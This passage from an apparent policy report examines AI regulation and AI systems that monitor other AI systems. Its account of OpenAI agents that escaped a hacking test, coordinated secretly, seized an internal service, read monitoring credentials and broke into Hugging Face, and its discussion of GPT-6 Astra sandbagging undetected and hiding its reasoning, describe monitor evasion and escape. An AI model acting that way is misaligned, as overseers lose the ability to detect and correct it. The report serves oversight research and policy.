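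The FCA is doing all this under its existing powers. Its chief executive, Rathi, told members of Parliament in October that it wasn't asking for new powers over AI, at least not yet, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026). In his speech *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI* (2026), he called for more attention to risks that affect the whole financial system. He also said that "legislation will never keep up," as quoted in PYMNTS's *FCA Boss Warns AI is Moving Faster Than The Law* (2026).

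A regulator of frontier AI could copy much of this design, but it would gain less from comparing firms, because it would have perhaps a dozen instead of thousands. Most of the benefit would come from searching the enormous logs that each developer's agents produce.

### Why governments adopt AI slowly

Most governments don't have such a plan. *The AI Adoption Gap* (Vaintrob, 2025) argued that the US federal government was falling behind private companies in using AI, and that the gap would probably widen. Private-sector job advertisements were four times as likely to involve AI as public-sector ones, and public-sector professionals reported using AI less than most Americans did. The Defense Department accounted for 70% to 90% of federal AI contracts, which left few for the civilian agencies that would have to govern AI.

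This evidence is indirect, since job advertisements and contracts show what an organisation is trying to acquire, not what its staff use. Vaintrob also acknowledged signs of faster adoption. Civilian agencies disclosed more than twice as many AI uses in 2024 as in 2023, and OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for government in January 2025.

She still expected the gap to widen because its causes are old and hard to remove. Agencies have few technical staff, slow purchasing rules, outdated computer systems and sensitive data scattered across incompatible formats. Officials who try something new risk blame if it fails and get little reward if it works. Even a constant delay would matter more as AI improves. Suppose an agency always uses AI that is a year old, and the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months. When the best systems can do 16-hour tasks, the agency's can do 2-hour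 tasks. A year later, the best systems could do 128-hour tasks and the agency's could do 16-hour tasks.

The federal government's inventory of its AI uses now has 3,611 entries. Agencies class 445 of them, about 12%, as high-impact, which broadly means that the AI's output is a main basis for decisions that seriously affect people's rights or safety. Adoption has therefore spread widely, but the total is a poor measure of its depth, because a drafting assistant in one office and a system that screens millions of benefit claims would each count as one use. The total also doesn't measure whether regulators are catching up with the firms they regulate.

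British finance allows a rough comparison between firms' use of AI and their regulator's. In a survey that the Bank of England and the FCA published in October 2026, 86% of 196 firms used AI, up from 75% in 2024, though the questions and the mix of firms had changed. Legal 500 reports that 80% of the 105 firms that answered the full survey had deployed AI agents, mostly to support human decisions. The FCA was still building its main supervisory agents at that point.

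Agencies that are slow to adopt AI may later have to adopt it in a rush. Starting early gives an agency time to train its staff, try AI on small tasks and build some of its own tools. If it waits for a crisis, it will have less time for testing and security, and it may have to buy from a few powerful companies on their terms. The systems will also be more capable by then, and so more dangerous if they fail. For example, if criminals used an AI model to write cyberattacks against hundreds of hospitals, an agency might need to sort thousands of incident reports in a week. It could give an AI system access to confidential medical networks before anyone had checked whether the system could tell an urgent report from a trivial one.

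Vaintrob is just as worried about hasty adoption before a crisis. People who control a government's AI systems could influence its decisions in ways that are hard to notice or reverse, or use the systems to access sensitive data. Agencies might use unreliable AI where mistakes would be very harmful, such as in military systems that could escalate a conflict. Foreign governments might see rapid adoption as a threat and automate more recklessly. An agency that depends heavily on AI suppliers could become less willing or able to oversee them.

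She therefore rejects a general policy of speeding up or slowing down adoption. Hiring technical staff, repairing government data, and letting one agency rely on another's approval of a product would make it both faster and safer. She wants safeguards to be few and easy to follow, because an overloaded agency will drop burdensome ones in an emergency, when it needs them most. In case the rush comes anyway, she suggests preparing teams of AI experts that the government could borrow at short notice.

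### Which compliance work AI can take over

Firms usually have more freedom than agencies to adopt AI, and the cost of compliance gives them a good reason to. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026) cites research finding that the average American firm spends 1.34% of its labour costs on tasks related to regulation. O'Keefe and Frazier generally disagree about how strictly to regulate AI, but both expect "automated compliance", in which AI does much of this work cheaply.

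AI is well suited to helping frontier developers comply with regulation, because much of the required work happens on computers. AI systems can attack a model to find its weaknesses, run safety benchmarks, help explain how a model reaches its answers and help protect model files from theft. They can also follow changes in the law, turn them into internal procedures, train staff, write reports and correspond with regulators. Some developers already use AI to look for weaknesses in their models.

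Other burdens would remain. AI agents can't physically guard a data centre or replace human testers where a rule requires them. If developers had to wait six months before publishing a model file, better AI wouldn't shorten the wait. Firms also can't use the staff and computing power taken up by compliance for other work. The table applies these distinctions to a developer whose model writes attacks on software.

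| Duty | What AI could do | Cost that would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Test the model before release | Run thousands of trial attacks and grade most of them | Computing power, and experts who look for dangers that the tests miss |
| Report serious incidents | Search the logs and draft reports | Staff who check the drafts and answer for them |
| Protect the model file | Watch for intruders on the network | Guards and secure hardware |
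| Sell only to approved customers | Check applications and flag suspicious use | Sales to the customers it refuses |
| Wait six months before publishing the file | Very little | The delay itself |

Automation should help most with the second duty and hardly at all with the last. Even within the first duty, running tests is much easier to automate than designing them.

The legal scholar Paul Ohm expects AI to bring compliance costs close to zero. O'Keefe and Frazier expect more of the cost to remain, and they point out that even if compliance will become cheap, legislators still have to decide what to do until then. Small developers have the most to gain from lower costs, because large companies can more easily afford compliance departments.

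### A trigger for a reporting duty

Legislators who regulate early may burden small firms with compliance work that AI will soon do at little cost. If they wait, the harm they want to prevent may happen before they pass a rule. O'Keefe and Frazier propose an "automatability trigger", a clause under which a rule takes effect only once AI can do the compliance work accurately and cheaply. Supporters of regulation would accept a delay, and in return opponents would agree to a binding rule in advance.

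Their example is a law against exporting the files of models that would greatly help an untrained person engineer a pathogen. It would take effect one month after the secretary of commerce determined that an automated test could identify such models. The numbers in their clause are placeholders, and legislators would need different ones for other duties.

Suppose Congress required developers to search their AI agents' logs and report every serious incident within 72 hours. Anthropic's monitor flags about 100,000 transcripts a week. If each took ten minutes to read, a developer would need more than 400 full-time staff to read that many. Congress might therefore include a trigger in the law that delays the requirement until AI can do the search.

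O'Keefe and Frazier's limit of 1% for each kind of error might be reasonable for classifying a few dozen models a year, but it would allow too many false alarms here. Suppose 20 of the 100,000 transcripts contain a serious incident. A tool with 1% error rates would find nearly all 20, but it would also flag about 1,000 harmless transcripts, so only about one alarm in 50 would be real. For half the alarms to be real, the tool could wrongly flag only about 0.02% of harmless transcripts. The table compares the two triggers, with illustrative values for the reporting duty.

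| | O'Keefe and Frazier's export rule | Reporting duty |
|---|---|---|
| What the AI must do | Decide whether the law covers a model | Find serious incidents in agents' logs and draft reports |
| Accuracy | At most 1% false alarms and 1% misses | At most 0.02% false alarms and 1% misses |
| Price | At most $10,000 per model | At most 1 cent per transcript, or about $52,000 a year for 100,000 a week |
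| Help for human reviewers | A summary that is easy to interpret | A draft that quotes the relevant lines of the log |
| Who certifies it | The secretary of commerce | The secretary, within 60 days of receiving test results from CAISSI |
| When the rule starts | One month after certification | One month after certification, or after two years at the latest |

CAISSI could test the tool on transcripts that it keeps secret. To be 95% confident that the tool met both limits, CAISSI would need about 300 transcripts with serious incidents and no misses, and 15,000 harmless ones with no false alarms. Confirming that the 15,000 were harmless would take 2,500 hours at ten minutes each, more than a year's work for one person. CAISSI would probably also have to stage many of the 300 incidents, and a tool that finds staged incidents may still miss real ones.

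A developer that disliked the duty could try to keep any tool from qualifying. It might record its agents' work in a format that outside software can't read, or refuse to supply real transcripts for the test. If the tool ran on the developer's own model, the developer could raise the price of access until the tool cost more than 1 cent per transcript. Congress could counter the first two tactics by requiring standard logs and sample transcripts from the start, which would be fairly cheap. The two-year limit would make all three tactics less rewarding.

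After the duty took effect, the easiest way to cheat would be to leave things out of the logs. O'Keefe and Frazier suggest rewarding firms that use an approved tool properly, for instance with fewer inspections or a presumption that they complied. Firms that gave the tool misleading or incomplete information would lose these benefits, but only if someone detected it.

A subtler developer could run the tool privately and adjust its agents until the alarms stopped. The agents might then learn to describe dangerous actions in harmless words. O'Keefe and Frazier see a similar danger in their own example, where someone could use the official test to help train a model to engineer pathogens. Embedded evaluators could help by comparing a random sample of transcripts with what the agents did on the company's systems.

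### Rules that arrive too late

O'Keefe and Frazier accept that a trigger could delay a rule while people suffer the harm the rule was meant to prevent. In *AI Will Automate Compliance. How Can AI Policy Capitalize?*, a shorter version of their argument in Lawfare, they reply that AI too weak to automate compliance is probably also less dangerous. They limit this claim to dangers that grow with AI's general ability.

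Events in 2026 count against even the limited claim. That year an OpenAI agent could already break into Hugging Face, while METR found AI-designed evaluations useless. An attacker gets clear feedback because a break-in either works or fails, but deciding whether an incident is serious takes judgement, which AI has been slower to acquire. The trigger may therefore come latest for the rules that depend most on judgement, including some of those against the worst dangers. In O'Keefe and Frazier's pathogen example, current tests still rely heavily on human experts.

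O'Keefe and Frazier also argue that a trigger would encourage companies to develop compliance tools by promising them a market. Independent software companies would have that incentive, but a frontier developer might prefer to postpone the duty. O'Keefe and Frazier's suggestions for speeding up the work include paying for datasets, promising in advance to buy successful tools and giving their makers early access to restricted models.

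An administration opposed to regulation could also stall the rule for a long time. O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge this risk, since nothing in their clause would force the secretary of commerce to certify a tool. The Trump administration's opposition to binding rules makes this a practical concern. O'Keefe and Frazier note that legislators could add provisions to compel a decision. However, a deadline alone might only produce a quick refusal, which is why the reporting duty above would start after two years even without a certified tool. Any fixed date could be too early or too late, as they point out, but it would at least limit the delay.

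For incident reporting, Congress could avoid most of the problem by splitting the duty in two. Developers could immediately start reporting the incidents they already know about, since this needs little staff time and no new AI. The trigger would then delay only the expensive search through all the logs for incidents nobody has noticed.

### Paperwork written and read by machines

If a firm's AI writes a report and a regulator's AI reads it, both organisations can meet their deadlines without anyone learning anything. Automation could also increase paperwork. A regulator has less reason to limit its questions when answering them costs firms almost nothing, and firms have less reason to keep their answers short.

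O'Keefe and Frazier mostly see automation on both sides as an advantage. A firm's AI could ask the regulator's AI whether a planned product is legal and get an answer almost immediately. The regulator could build its system so that officials would read the firm's confidential information only if a dispute arose. Firms' systems could also comment on many versions of a proposed rule, and the regulator's could analyse the comments, so officials would learn more about each option before choosing one. But AI could also multiply the number of comments. If the 700,000 comments on the air-pollution limit already overwhelmed human readers, such an increase could leave officials entirely dependent on AI summaries.

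Their safeguards only partly address the objection. They want fixed rules for how the two sides' systems interact, and they think many tasks of government should remain exclusively human. Their trigger also requires a summary that people can check. In the Lawfare article, they add that firms already often submit inaccurate or outdated information, and that many agencies lack the resources to do anything about it. Automated reports could easily be better than that, but they would still achieve little if no official understood them well enough to act.

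The danger is greatest when the regulator's AI checks only whether a report is complete and consistent. A well-written false report would pass, especially if both systems ran on similar models and shared blind spots. Mills's plan is less exposed because the FCA would also look at trades, complaints and prices, which are harder to invent than a description of good practice. A regulator could test the whole process by having a few firms submit reports with serious errors and counting how many errors reached a supervisor.

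## AI systems that monitor and test other AI systems

Frontier developers use AI overseers mainly to monitor and test other AI systems. A monitor reads an AI system's real work and passes suspicious cases to people. A testing agent invents situations, runs a system through them and reports how it behaved. Developers use both because their agents produce far more work than staff could read. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says people can't approve every action in a long chain, and recommends that they step in at set points, chosen by how risky and reversible each action is.

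### What a monitor does

An agent might spend several hours working on a piece of software. Monitoring that session usually takes five steps:

1. The developer's systems record the session, including the agent's instructions, the commands it ran and its chain of thought, which is the reasoning it writes out as it works.
2. The monitor, usually another language model, reads the record and rates how likely it is that the agent did something harmful, such as deceiving a user.
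3. If the rating passes a threshold, the monitor flags the session. Other AI systems may then discard the weak cases and summarise the rest.
4. A person reads the most serious cases and dismisses them or raises the alarm.
5. Staff stop the agent, repair any damage and fix whatever allowed the problem.

An agent's chain of thought is often more useful for monitoring than its actions. For example, an agent might delete a test from a program because the test was out of date, or to hide a mistake that the test exposed. The deletion looks the same in both cases, but the reasoning before it may show why the agent did it.

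Monitors that check actions in advance, like Anthropic's, can prevent harm, but they have to judge quickly from an unfinished record. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) points out that they also generally stop only a single action, and the agent then keeps working.

### What a testing agent does

A testing agent checks for a specific problem, such as a model hiding its mistakes. It writes a scenario in which this could happen, such as an invented company with a manager who is impatient for good news. It then plays the manager, messaging the model and adapting to its replies. A judge, often a separate AI model, scores the transcripts, and staff receive a report with the worst examples. Anthropic's Petri tool works roughly like this.

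Testing can reveal a rare behaviour before a model is released, whereas a monitor can only catch it once it has happened. But a model that recognises a test may hide how it normally behaves. Anthropic's researchers trained one model, "Hacker-Opus", to be misaligned. Standard alignment tests failed to distinguish it from the company's ordinary models, according to Pistillo and colleagues.

### How laboratories oversee their own agents

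*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) applies three methods of safety analysis from industries such as aviation and nuclear power to the monitoring of coding agents inside AI companies. The first checks whether a published safety plan assigns every task to somebody. The second looks for ways an instruction could fail, such as an order to stop an agent coming too late. The third examines how ordinary working habits can weaken a system even when nothing has broken.

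They applied these methods to a generic developer they pieced together from public documents. The table shows what OpenAI and Anthropic have said about their own practice, as reported by Pistillo and colleagues and by Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab’s own code*.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | About 99.9% of internal coding traffic | Published figures cover only its most-used internal platform |
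| Delay | The monitor reviews a session about 30 minutes after it ends | People almost always review a selected transcript within a week |
| Share that reaches people | 0.001% to 0.01% of coding sessions | About 50 transcripts a week, or at most one in a million |

Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 gives a figure of 50 summaries a week, while Help Net Security reports about 30. At either rate, people could check only a tiny sample.

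OpenAI's coverage figure is accurate as far as outsiders can tell, but it is easy to misread. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that high coverage of one kind of activity can leave important gaps elsewhere. For example, OpenAI's monitors of written reasoning focused on coding, but the company's worst known incident began in research.

The delay matters because an agent's code can enter the company's software before the monitor has rated the session. Whoever approves the code then has to rely on the agent's own explanation, the colleague who submitted it and standing rules. Carlucci and colleagues think even a careful reviewer will tend to confirm the agent's explanation instead of judging the code independently.

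They also found four tasks for which the public documents name nobody responsible: keeping the rules on access up to date, assessing catastrophic risk and writing the quarterly summaries (both required by California law), pausing or restricting a model, and reporting incidents. The documents name someone who can put a model into temporary use before an audit is finished, but nobody who can withdraw it. The companies may well have people in these roles, but an outside examiner would need to know who they are, because an order to pause a model is only useful if somebody has the authority to give it.

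Oversight can also weaken gradually. Staff grant exceptions, remove monitoring rules that have never caught anything, and leave the number of reviewers unchanged while the amount of code grows. Each choice is reasonable, but together they weaken every safeguard at the same time. A new model can cause a sudden gap in monitoring because the monitor's settings suit the old one. As agents write more of the company's tests and documentation, reviewers come to judge later work by the agents' habits.

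Carlucci and colleagues had no operational data, so they haven't shown that any of this happens at a particular company. They acknowledge that other analysts might have listed different dangers. Their analysis of gradual weakening also assumes that nobody is trying to defeat the safeguards, though a misaligned agent might try to. To find out what happens in practice, they want developers to give auditors confidential figures on coverage, delays and exceptions, and to publish summaries.

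### Why most alerts are false

Suppose a company's agents complete one million sessions in a week, of which 100 are harmful. Its monitor detects 95% of the harmful sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. It raises 95 real alerts and about 1,000 false ones, so only about one alert in eleven is real. As with the tool for reporting incidents, harmless cases are so common that even a low error rate produces more false alerts than real ones.

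Reading every alert would take about 183 hours at ten minutes each, or a week's work for four or five people. If reviewers had time for only 50 alerts and chose them at random, they would find about four of the 100 harmful sessions. The next table shows how the result changes under other assumptions.

| Assumption | Real alerts | False alerts | Share that are real | Hours of reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
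| Starting values | 95 | 1,000 | 9% | 183 |
| 99% detection instead of 95% | 99 | 1,000 | 9% | 183 |
| 10 harmful sessions instead of 100 | 9 or 10 | 1,000 | 1% | 168 |
| 0.01% false alarms instead of 0.1% | 95 | 100 | 49% | 33 |
| A second AI check that keeps 95% of real alerts and 5% of false ones | 90 | 50 | 64% | 23 |

Better detection hardly changes the reviewers' workload, because nearly all of it comes from false alarms. A second check reduces the workload a great deal, but it loses five more real cases, and it would lose more if it had the same blind spots as the monitor. The third row is the most worrying, because if only one alert in a hundred is real, a reviewer who has dismissed 99 in a row will find it hard to read the next one carefully.

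The starting false alarm rate is realistic. Anthropic's monitor flags one or two transcripts per thousand, but the company produces perhaps 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, so the flags need heavy filtering before people see them. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports a much lower rate at OpenAI, where a monitor read tens of millions of coding sessions over five months and raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity and none of the highest severity. Many of the 1,000 came from OpenAI staff testing the monitor. The monitor also flagged every case that employees had reported separately, but that comparison leaves out any case both missed.

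Anthropic had to look for very rare events when it searched old records for cases in which its models had broken into outside systems. Its first search missed a set of transcripts in which models had internet access, and so missed an incident from January 2026. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. According to Anthropic, a simple scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million, which Claude then read. The search found the four known incidents again and no others. Even a false alarm rate of one in a million would have produced about 480 false alerts, compared with four real cases. Finding those four again is a weak test of whether the search missed others, because Anthropic already knew what the four looked like.

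### How OpenAI missed the Hugging Face attack

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking a test of hacking skill called ExploitGym. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' maximum capability. The agents were supposed to have no internet access, but they got out and looked for solutions to the test. OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes several earlier warnings.

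Around 26 May, an internal OpenAI team saw an agent reaching the internet without permission and using an improvised message board where agents left each other notes. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about suspicious activity in the research network. Responders traced it to ExploitGym and found the message board, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 4 July, the agents' heavy activity crashed the internal service they used for messages, and investigators found that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed cyber tests on 7 July.

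Agents were back on the internet the next day. They compromised parts of Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, running their own code on 41 of its servers. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI received an alert about its own systems on 19 July and connected the two events a day later.

A tool flagged the activity on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, but the people who investigated it underestimated what they had found, so detection was not the only failure. OpenAI says the significance of the agents' messages wasn't apparent to the leaders responsible for responding. The people who saw the warning signs therefore either didn't recognise the danger or didn't communicate it to those who could have acted.

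Coverage was also poor, because OpenAI's monitoring of written reasoning had focused on coding work rather than research workloads like this test. The company has since extended the monitoring and claims that the new system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but OpenAI made this judgement after learning what to look for. An earlier alert would also have helped only if somebody had decided to stop the test, which the responders in June did not do.

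OpenAI's new rule on false alarms may therefore be the more important change. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. This puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue. A later incident, in September, tested the new arrangements. Pistillo and colleagues report that a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours.

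The monitoring system can become a target. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that during the July incident, agents read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's systems, including credentials for sensors in its security monitoring tool. METR and the research group Redwood Research found that the agents made less effort to avoid people than to avoid automated checks, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. This is a good reason to keep human reviewers, even if they can read very little.

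Nobody outside the companies knows how good those reviewers are. Apollo has tested the monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI by planting bad behaviour in real records and counting how much the monitors missed, but neither company has published a similar test of the people who read the alerts. Pistillo and colleagues, who work at Apollo, propose planting flaws throughout the agents' work and measuring how many get past both the monitors and the people. American airports already do something similar by showing security staff fake images of weapons on their X-ray screens.

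They also want companies to report how much time passes between an agent's action and its correction, because a bad incident could overwhelm the reviewers. At 50 transcripts a week, reviewers would need nearly two years to read 5,000 alerts. They would surely work faster in an emergency, but to finish within a few days they would have to work more than a hundred times as fast.

### GPT-6 Astra and written reasoning

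A monitor that reads a model's reasoning works only when that reasoning reveals what the model is doing, a property called monitorability. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and the model's documentation describes a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models, according to The Stack.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to write anything incriminating in its chain of thought, and better at controlling what it writes there. Forkast reports scores for this control of 16.1% for Sol and 60.9% for Astra. When testers told Astra to avoid detection, it could deliberately underperform on a test without the monitor detecting it, and it sometimes completed certain sabotage tasks undetected.

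These findings come mostly from tests in which people instructed Astra to hide, so they show what it can do rather than what it tends to do. OpenAI found no sign that Astra conceals messages inside innocent-looking text. It also considers Astra better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

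That last result is hard to interpret, because Astra may have misbehaved half as often or its misbehaviour may have been harder to see. OpenAI has other evidence that Astra respects restrictions better, so it may well have misbehaved less. But a low count of flags becomes weaker evidence of good behaviour as monitorability falls. OpenAI concludes that it needs ways to check alignment that don't depend on reading the chain of thought.

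Some outside experts worry more about Astra's successors. Astra uses a looped transformer, a design that repeats some of its internal processing before it writes anything, so more of its work can happen outside the written reasoning. Fortune (2026) reported fears that other companies would copy and extend the technique until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability. If only one company accepted weaker performance to keep its models' reasoning readable, it could lose customers to less careful rivals, which is a good argument for a common standard.

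### Can a weaker system oversee a stronger one?

Brundage's idea of using older models to check a new one would have weaker systems oversee a stronger one. *Confirmation bias* (2025) surveys methods that researchers have proposed to make this easier, such as debate, in which two strong models argue opposite sides in front of a weaker judge. In an encouraging early experiment, reported in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), people who answered difficult questions with help from an unreliable chatbot did much better than either the chatbot alone or people working without it.

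That experiment didn't show what happens as the gap in ability grows. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) treats oversight as a contest between an overseer and the system it checks, and gives each a chess-style rating. In chess, a player rated 400 points below an opponent wins about one game in eleven. A model's oversight rating rises with its general ability only within a range. Below that range the model is too weak to do the task at all, and above it extra ability no longer helps.

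Engels first tried the approach on a version of Nim, a simple mathematical game, and then on four other games: debate, a war game, a search for hidden flaws in code, and Mafia, a party game in which some players conceal their roles. In each game, performance followed a pattern that depended on the models' general ability. A developer could in principle use such patterns to estimate how much more capable than its overseer a new model can safely be.

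If the gap is too wide, a developer could cross it in steps. A trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Engels calls this nested oversight and shows that the number of steps has an optimum. The following example uses invented numbers and the standard chess formula. Suppose checking is easier than deceiving, which gives the overseer an advantage worth 400 points. Its chance of success is then

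1 / (1 + 10^((gap − 400) / 400))

If the new model is 400 points stronger, a direct check succeeds half the time. With two steps of 200 points, each check succeeds about 76% of the time, and both succeed about 58% of the time. With four steps of 100 points, each check succeeds 85% of the time, and all four succeed 52% of the time. Two steps therefore work better than one or four, but they still fail about 42% of the time.

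The calculation assumes that failures at different steps are unrelated, which is doubtful for models with similar training. Games also have a clear winner, but when an overseer wrongly approves a real model, the mistake may go unnoticed, and that model then oversees the next one.

### Automated alignment researchers

AI systems could also help fix the problems that monitors and tests find. In August 2026, researchers in the Anthropic Fellows Program published an experiment with automated alignment researchers, AI agents that design ways to make another model behave better. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) covers ten kinds of failure, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). For each one, the agents proposed training methods and data, and tried to improve the model's scores on several safety benchmarks while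 keeping most of its general ability.

The best methods significantly reduced all ten failures. They also improved results on a benchmark that the agents hadn't used and in longer conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. They worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, too. These results make it less likely that the agents had just found a trick for raising the original scores.

For comparison, 28 experienced human researchers each had one attempt and up to eight hours to devise a method for the same benchmarks. Their methods did worse than the agents' best, and giving the agents human ideas to start from didn't help. But because the comparison is between the best of the agents' methods and single, time-limited human attempts, it is better evidence that agents can easily search through many possible treatments than that they understand alignment better than researchers do.

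The agents could also measure their success against benchmarks. Much alignment research has no such measure, for instance when researchers must judge whether all the evidence about a new model shows that it is safe enough to use. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI agents working on such questions could produce convincing research with serious errors that neither people nor other agents notice. This could happen even if no agent was trying to sabotage the work. The developer would then wrongly believe that it had aligned its next model, which is worse than knowing that it had failed.

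The Anthropic Fellows' results don't contradict this argument, since they concern failures that researchers can already measure. Before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents secretly coordinated through an internal software service, a kind of failure that researchers had not characterised well until then.

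## Errors and biases that AI overseers share with the systems they check

An AI overseer may approve dangerous code by mistake, as a human examiner might. But four kinds of failure become more likely when the system it checks is also an AI model. The two may have correlated errors, making mistakes on the same cases more often than chance would predict. The overseer may overrate the code because it resembles the overseer's own work. It may protect the other model from the consequences of a bad report. Or it may itself be misaligned and approve the code to serve some aim of its own.

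Developers have to look for shared blind spots and deliberate concealment in different ways. A test with known answers can reveal a shared blind spot, but an overseer that is hiding something could pass any test it recognises as a test.

### What a second reviewer adds

The obvious remedy for a reviewer that misses things is another reviewer. How much this helps depends on whether the two miss the same faults. Suppose each misses a fault with probability p, and their misses have correlation r, which is 0 if the misses are unrelated and 1 if they always coincide. Both then miss the fault with probability

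p² + r·p(1 − p)

If two reviewers each miss 10% of faults, both miss 1% when their misses are uncorrelated and 5.5% when the correlation is 0.5. The additional 4.5 percentage points come from their shared blind spots. With that correlation, the second reviewer misses 55% of the faults that got past the first, although it misses only 10% of faults overall.

Adding more reviewers of the same kind helps little. The formula covers only two reviewers, but we can extend it simply by assuming that all the reviewers give the same verdict on a share r of the faults and judge the rest independently. The share of faults that all of them miss then can't fall below r × p, however many reviewers the developer adds.

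| Correlation r | Two reviewers both miss | Of the faults one misses, the other also misses | Ten reviewers all miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10% | Almost none |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 28% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 55% | 5% |
| 0.8 | 8.2% | 82% | 8% |

Real faults probably vary more gradually in difficulty, so extra reviewers would keep helping a little. Under the beta-binomial, a standard statistical model of this kind of variation, about 1.3% of faults would get past all ten reviewers if their correlation were 0.5, which is still more than would get past two unrelated reviewers.

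A weaker reviewer can be the better addition if its errors are unrelated to the first reviewer's. If the first reviewer misses 10% of faults, adding one that misses 30%, independently of the first, would cut the share that both miss to 3%. Adding one that also misses 10%, but tends to miss the same faults, would leave 5.5%.

### How alike the mistakes are

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions from Helm, a leaderboard run at Stanford. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the wrong answers. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figure was 42%, compared with about 13% by chance.

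These percentages measure how often two models make the same mistake when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong, so they aren't values of r. Some wrong answers also tempt people. In a third test, closer to the judgements an overseer has to make, twenty models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions. For average models from different companies, deviations from human ratings correlated at about 0.65. This probably overstates the similarity, since any mistake in a human rating would look like a mistake that all the models shared.

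Choosing a model from another company helped only modestly. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer more often if they came from the same company, by about 7 percentage points on the Hugging Face leaderboard and about 2 points on Helm. Accuracy had a larger effect on Helm, where agreement rose by nearly 14 points if both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between them.

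*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measures similarity by subtracting the agreement expected by chance. Two reviewers that each miss 10% of faults would agree 82% of the time by chance. If they agree 91% of the time, which is halfway from 82% to 100%, their score is 0.5. When reviewers can only catch or miss a fault and have equal miss rates, this score equals r in the formula. For multiple-choice questions, Goel and colleagues refined the score to count two different wrong answers as a disagreement and to account for each model's confidence.

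They then divided 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its band. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. The difficulty of the questions explained little of this similarity, and an early analysis suggested that using a different architecture may not be enough to prevent it.

Both studies used models that are now outdated, such as versions of Llama 3, and answering multiple-choice questions is a poor substitute for searching thousands of lines of code. If the trend has continued, today's frontier models share more mistakes than those models did, but developers would have to measure r for current overseers rather than take it from these studies.

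### Judges that favour work like their own

Goel and colleagues also tested whether AI judges favour models similar to themselves. Nine judges marked the answers of 39 models to 8,707 questions, without an answer key. The researchers measured each model's actual accuracy by giving it the same questions in multiple-choice form. On average, the correlation between a judge's scores and a model's similarity to that judge was 0.84.

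Some of this correlation is harmless, because an accurate model will resemble an accurate judge. But after the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For instance, a large Qwen model judged that a small Qwen model had answered 71% of questions correctly and a Llama model 67%. But the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the questions, with 51% to the small Qwen model's 41%.

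Kim and colleagues point out that a judge that gets a question wrong will mark the same wrong answer as correct when another model gives it, even if the judge doesn't favor its own style. For this reason, their judges overrated models less accurate than themselves. They also underrated more accurate models, because they marked right answers as wrong when those answers differed from their own.

Real favouritism is harder to establish, since a judge may prefer its own text because that text is better, as *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) notes. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) uses a design that can separate the two explanations. Judges from several model families score the same work, and no judge scores its own output. Suppose judge A gives an average of 8 points to reports by its sister models and 6 to reports by judge B's sister models, while judge B gives both groups an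 average of 7. If the judges favour their own families equally, the reports from A's family are really 1 point better. Favouritism adds 1 point to the gap in A's scores and takes 1 point from the gap in B's, which produces the observed gaps of 2 and 0.

Changing only the label on a text is a simpler test. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found that labeling a text as the judge's own work or as another model's work biases the verdict in both directions. Because the text stays the same, its quality can't explain the difference. Developers can easily remove such labels, though a judge may still react to a familiar style.

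None of these tests would find a bias that all the judges share. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) found such a bias by comparing AI judges with people. The AI judges' ratings of a model's behaviour tended to match the model's description of itself, but people's ratings of the same samples did not. Adding more AI judges or reversing the order of the samples doesn't correct this. If a model describes itself as cautious and five AI judges agree, a regulator might take this as confirmation even if human raters would have found no support for the model's claim.

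### Models that protect other models

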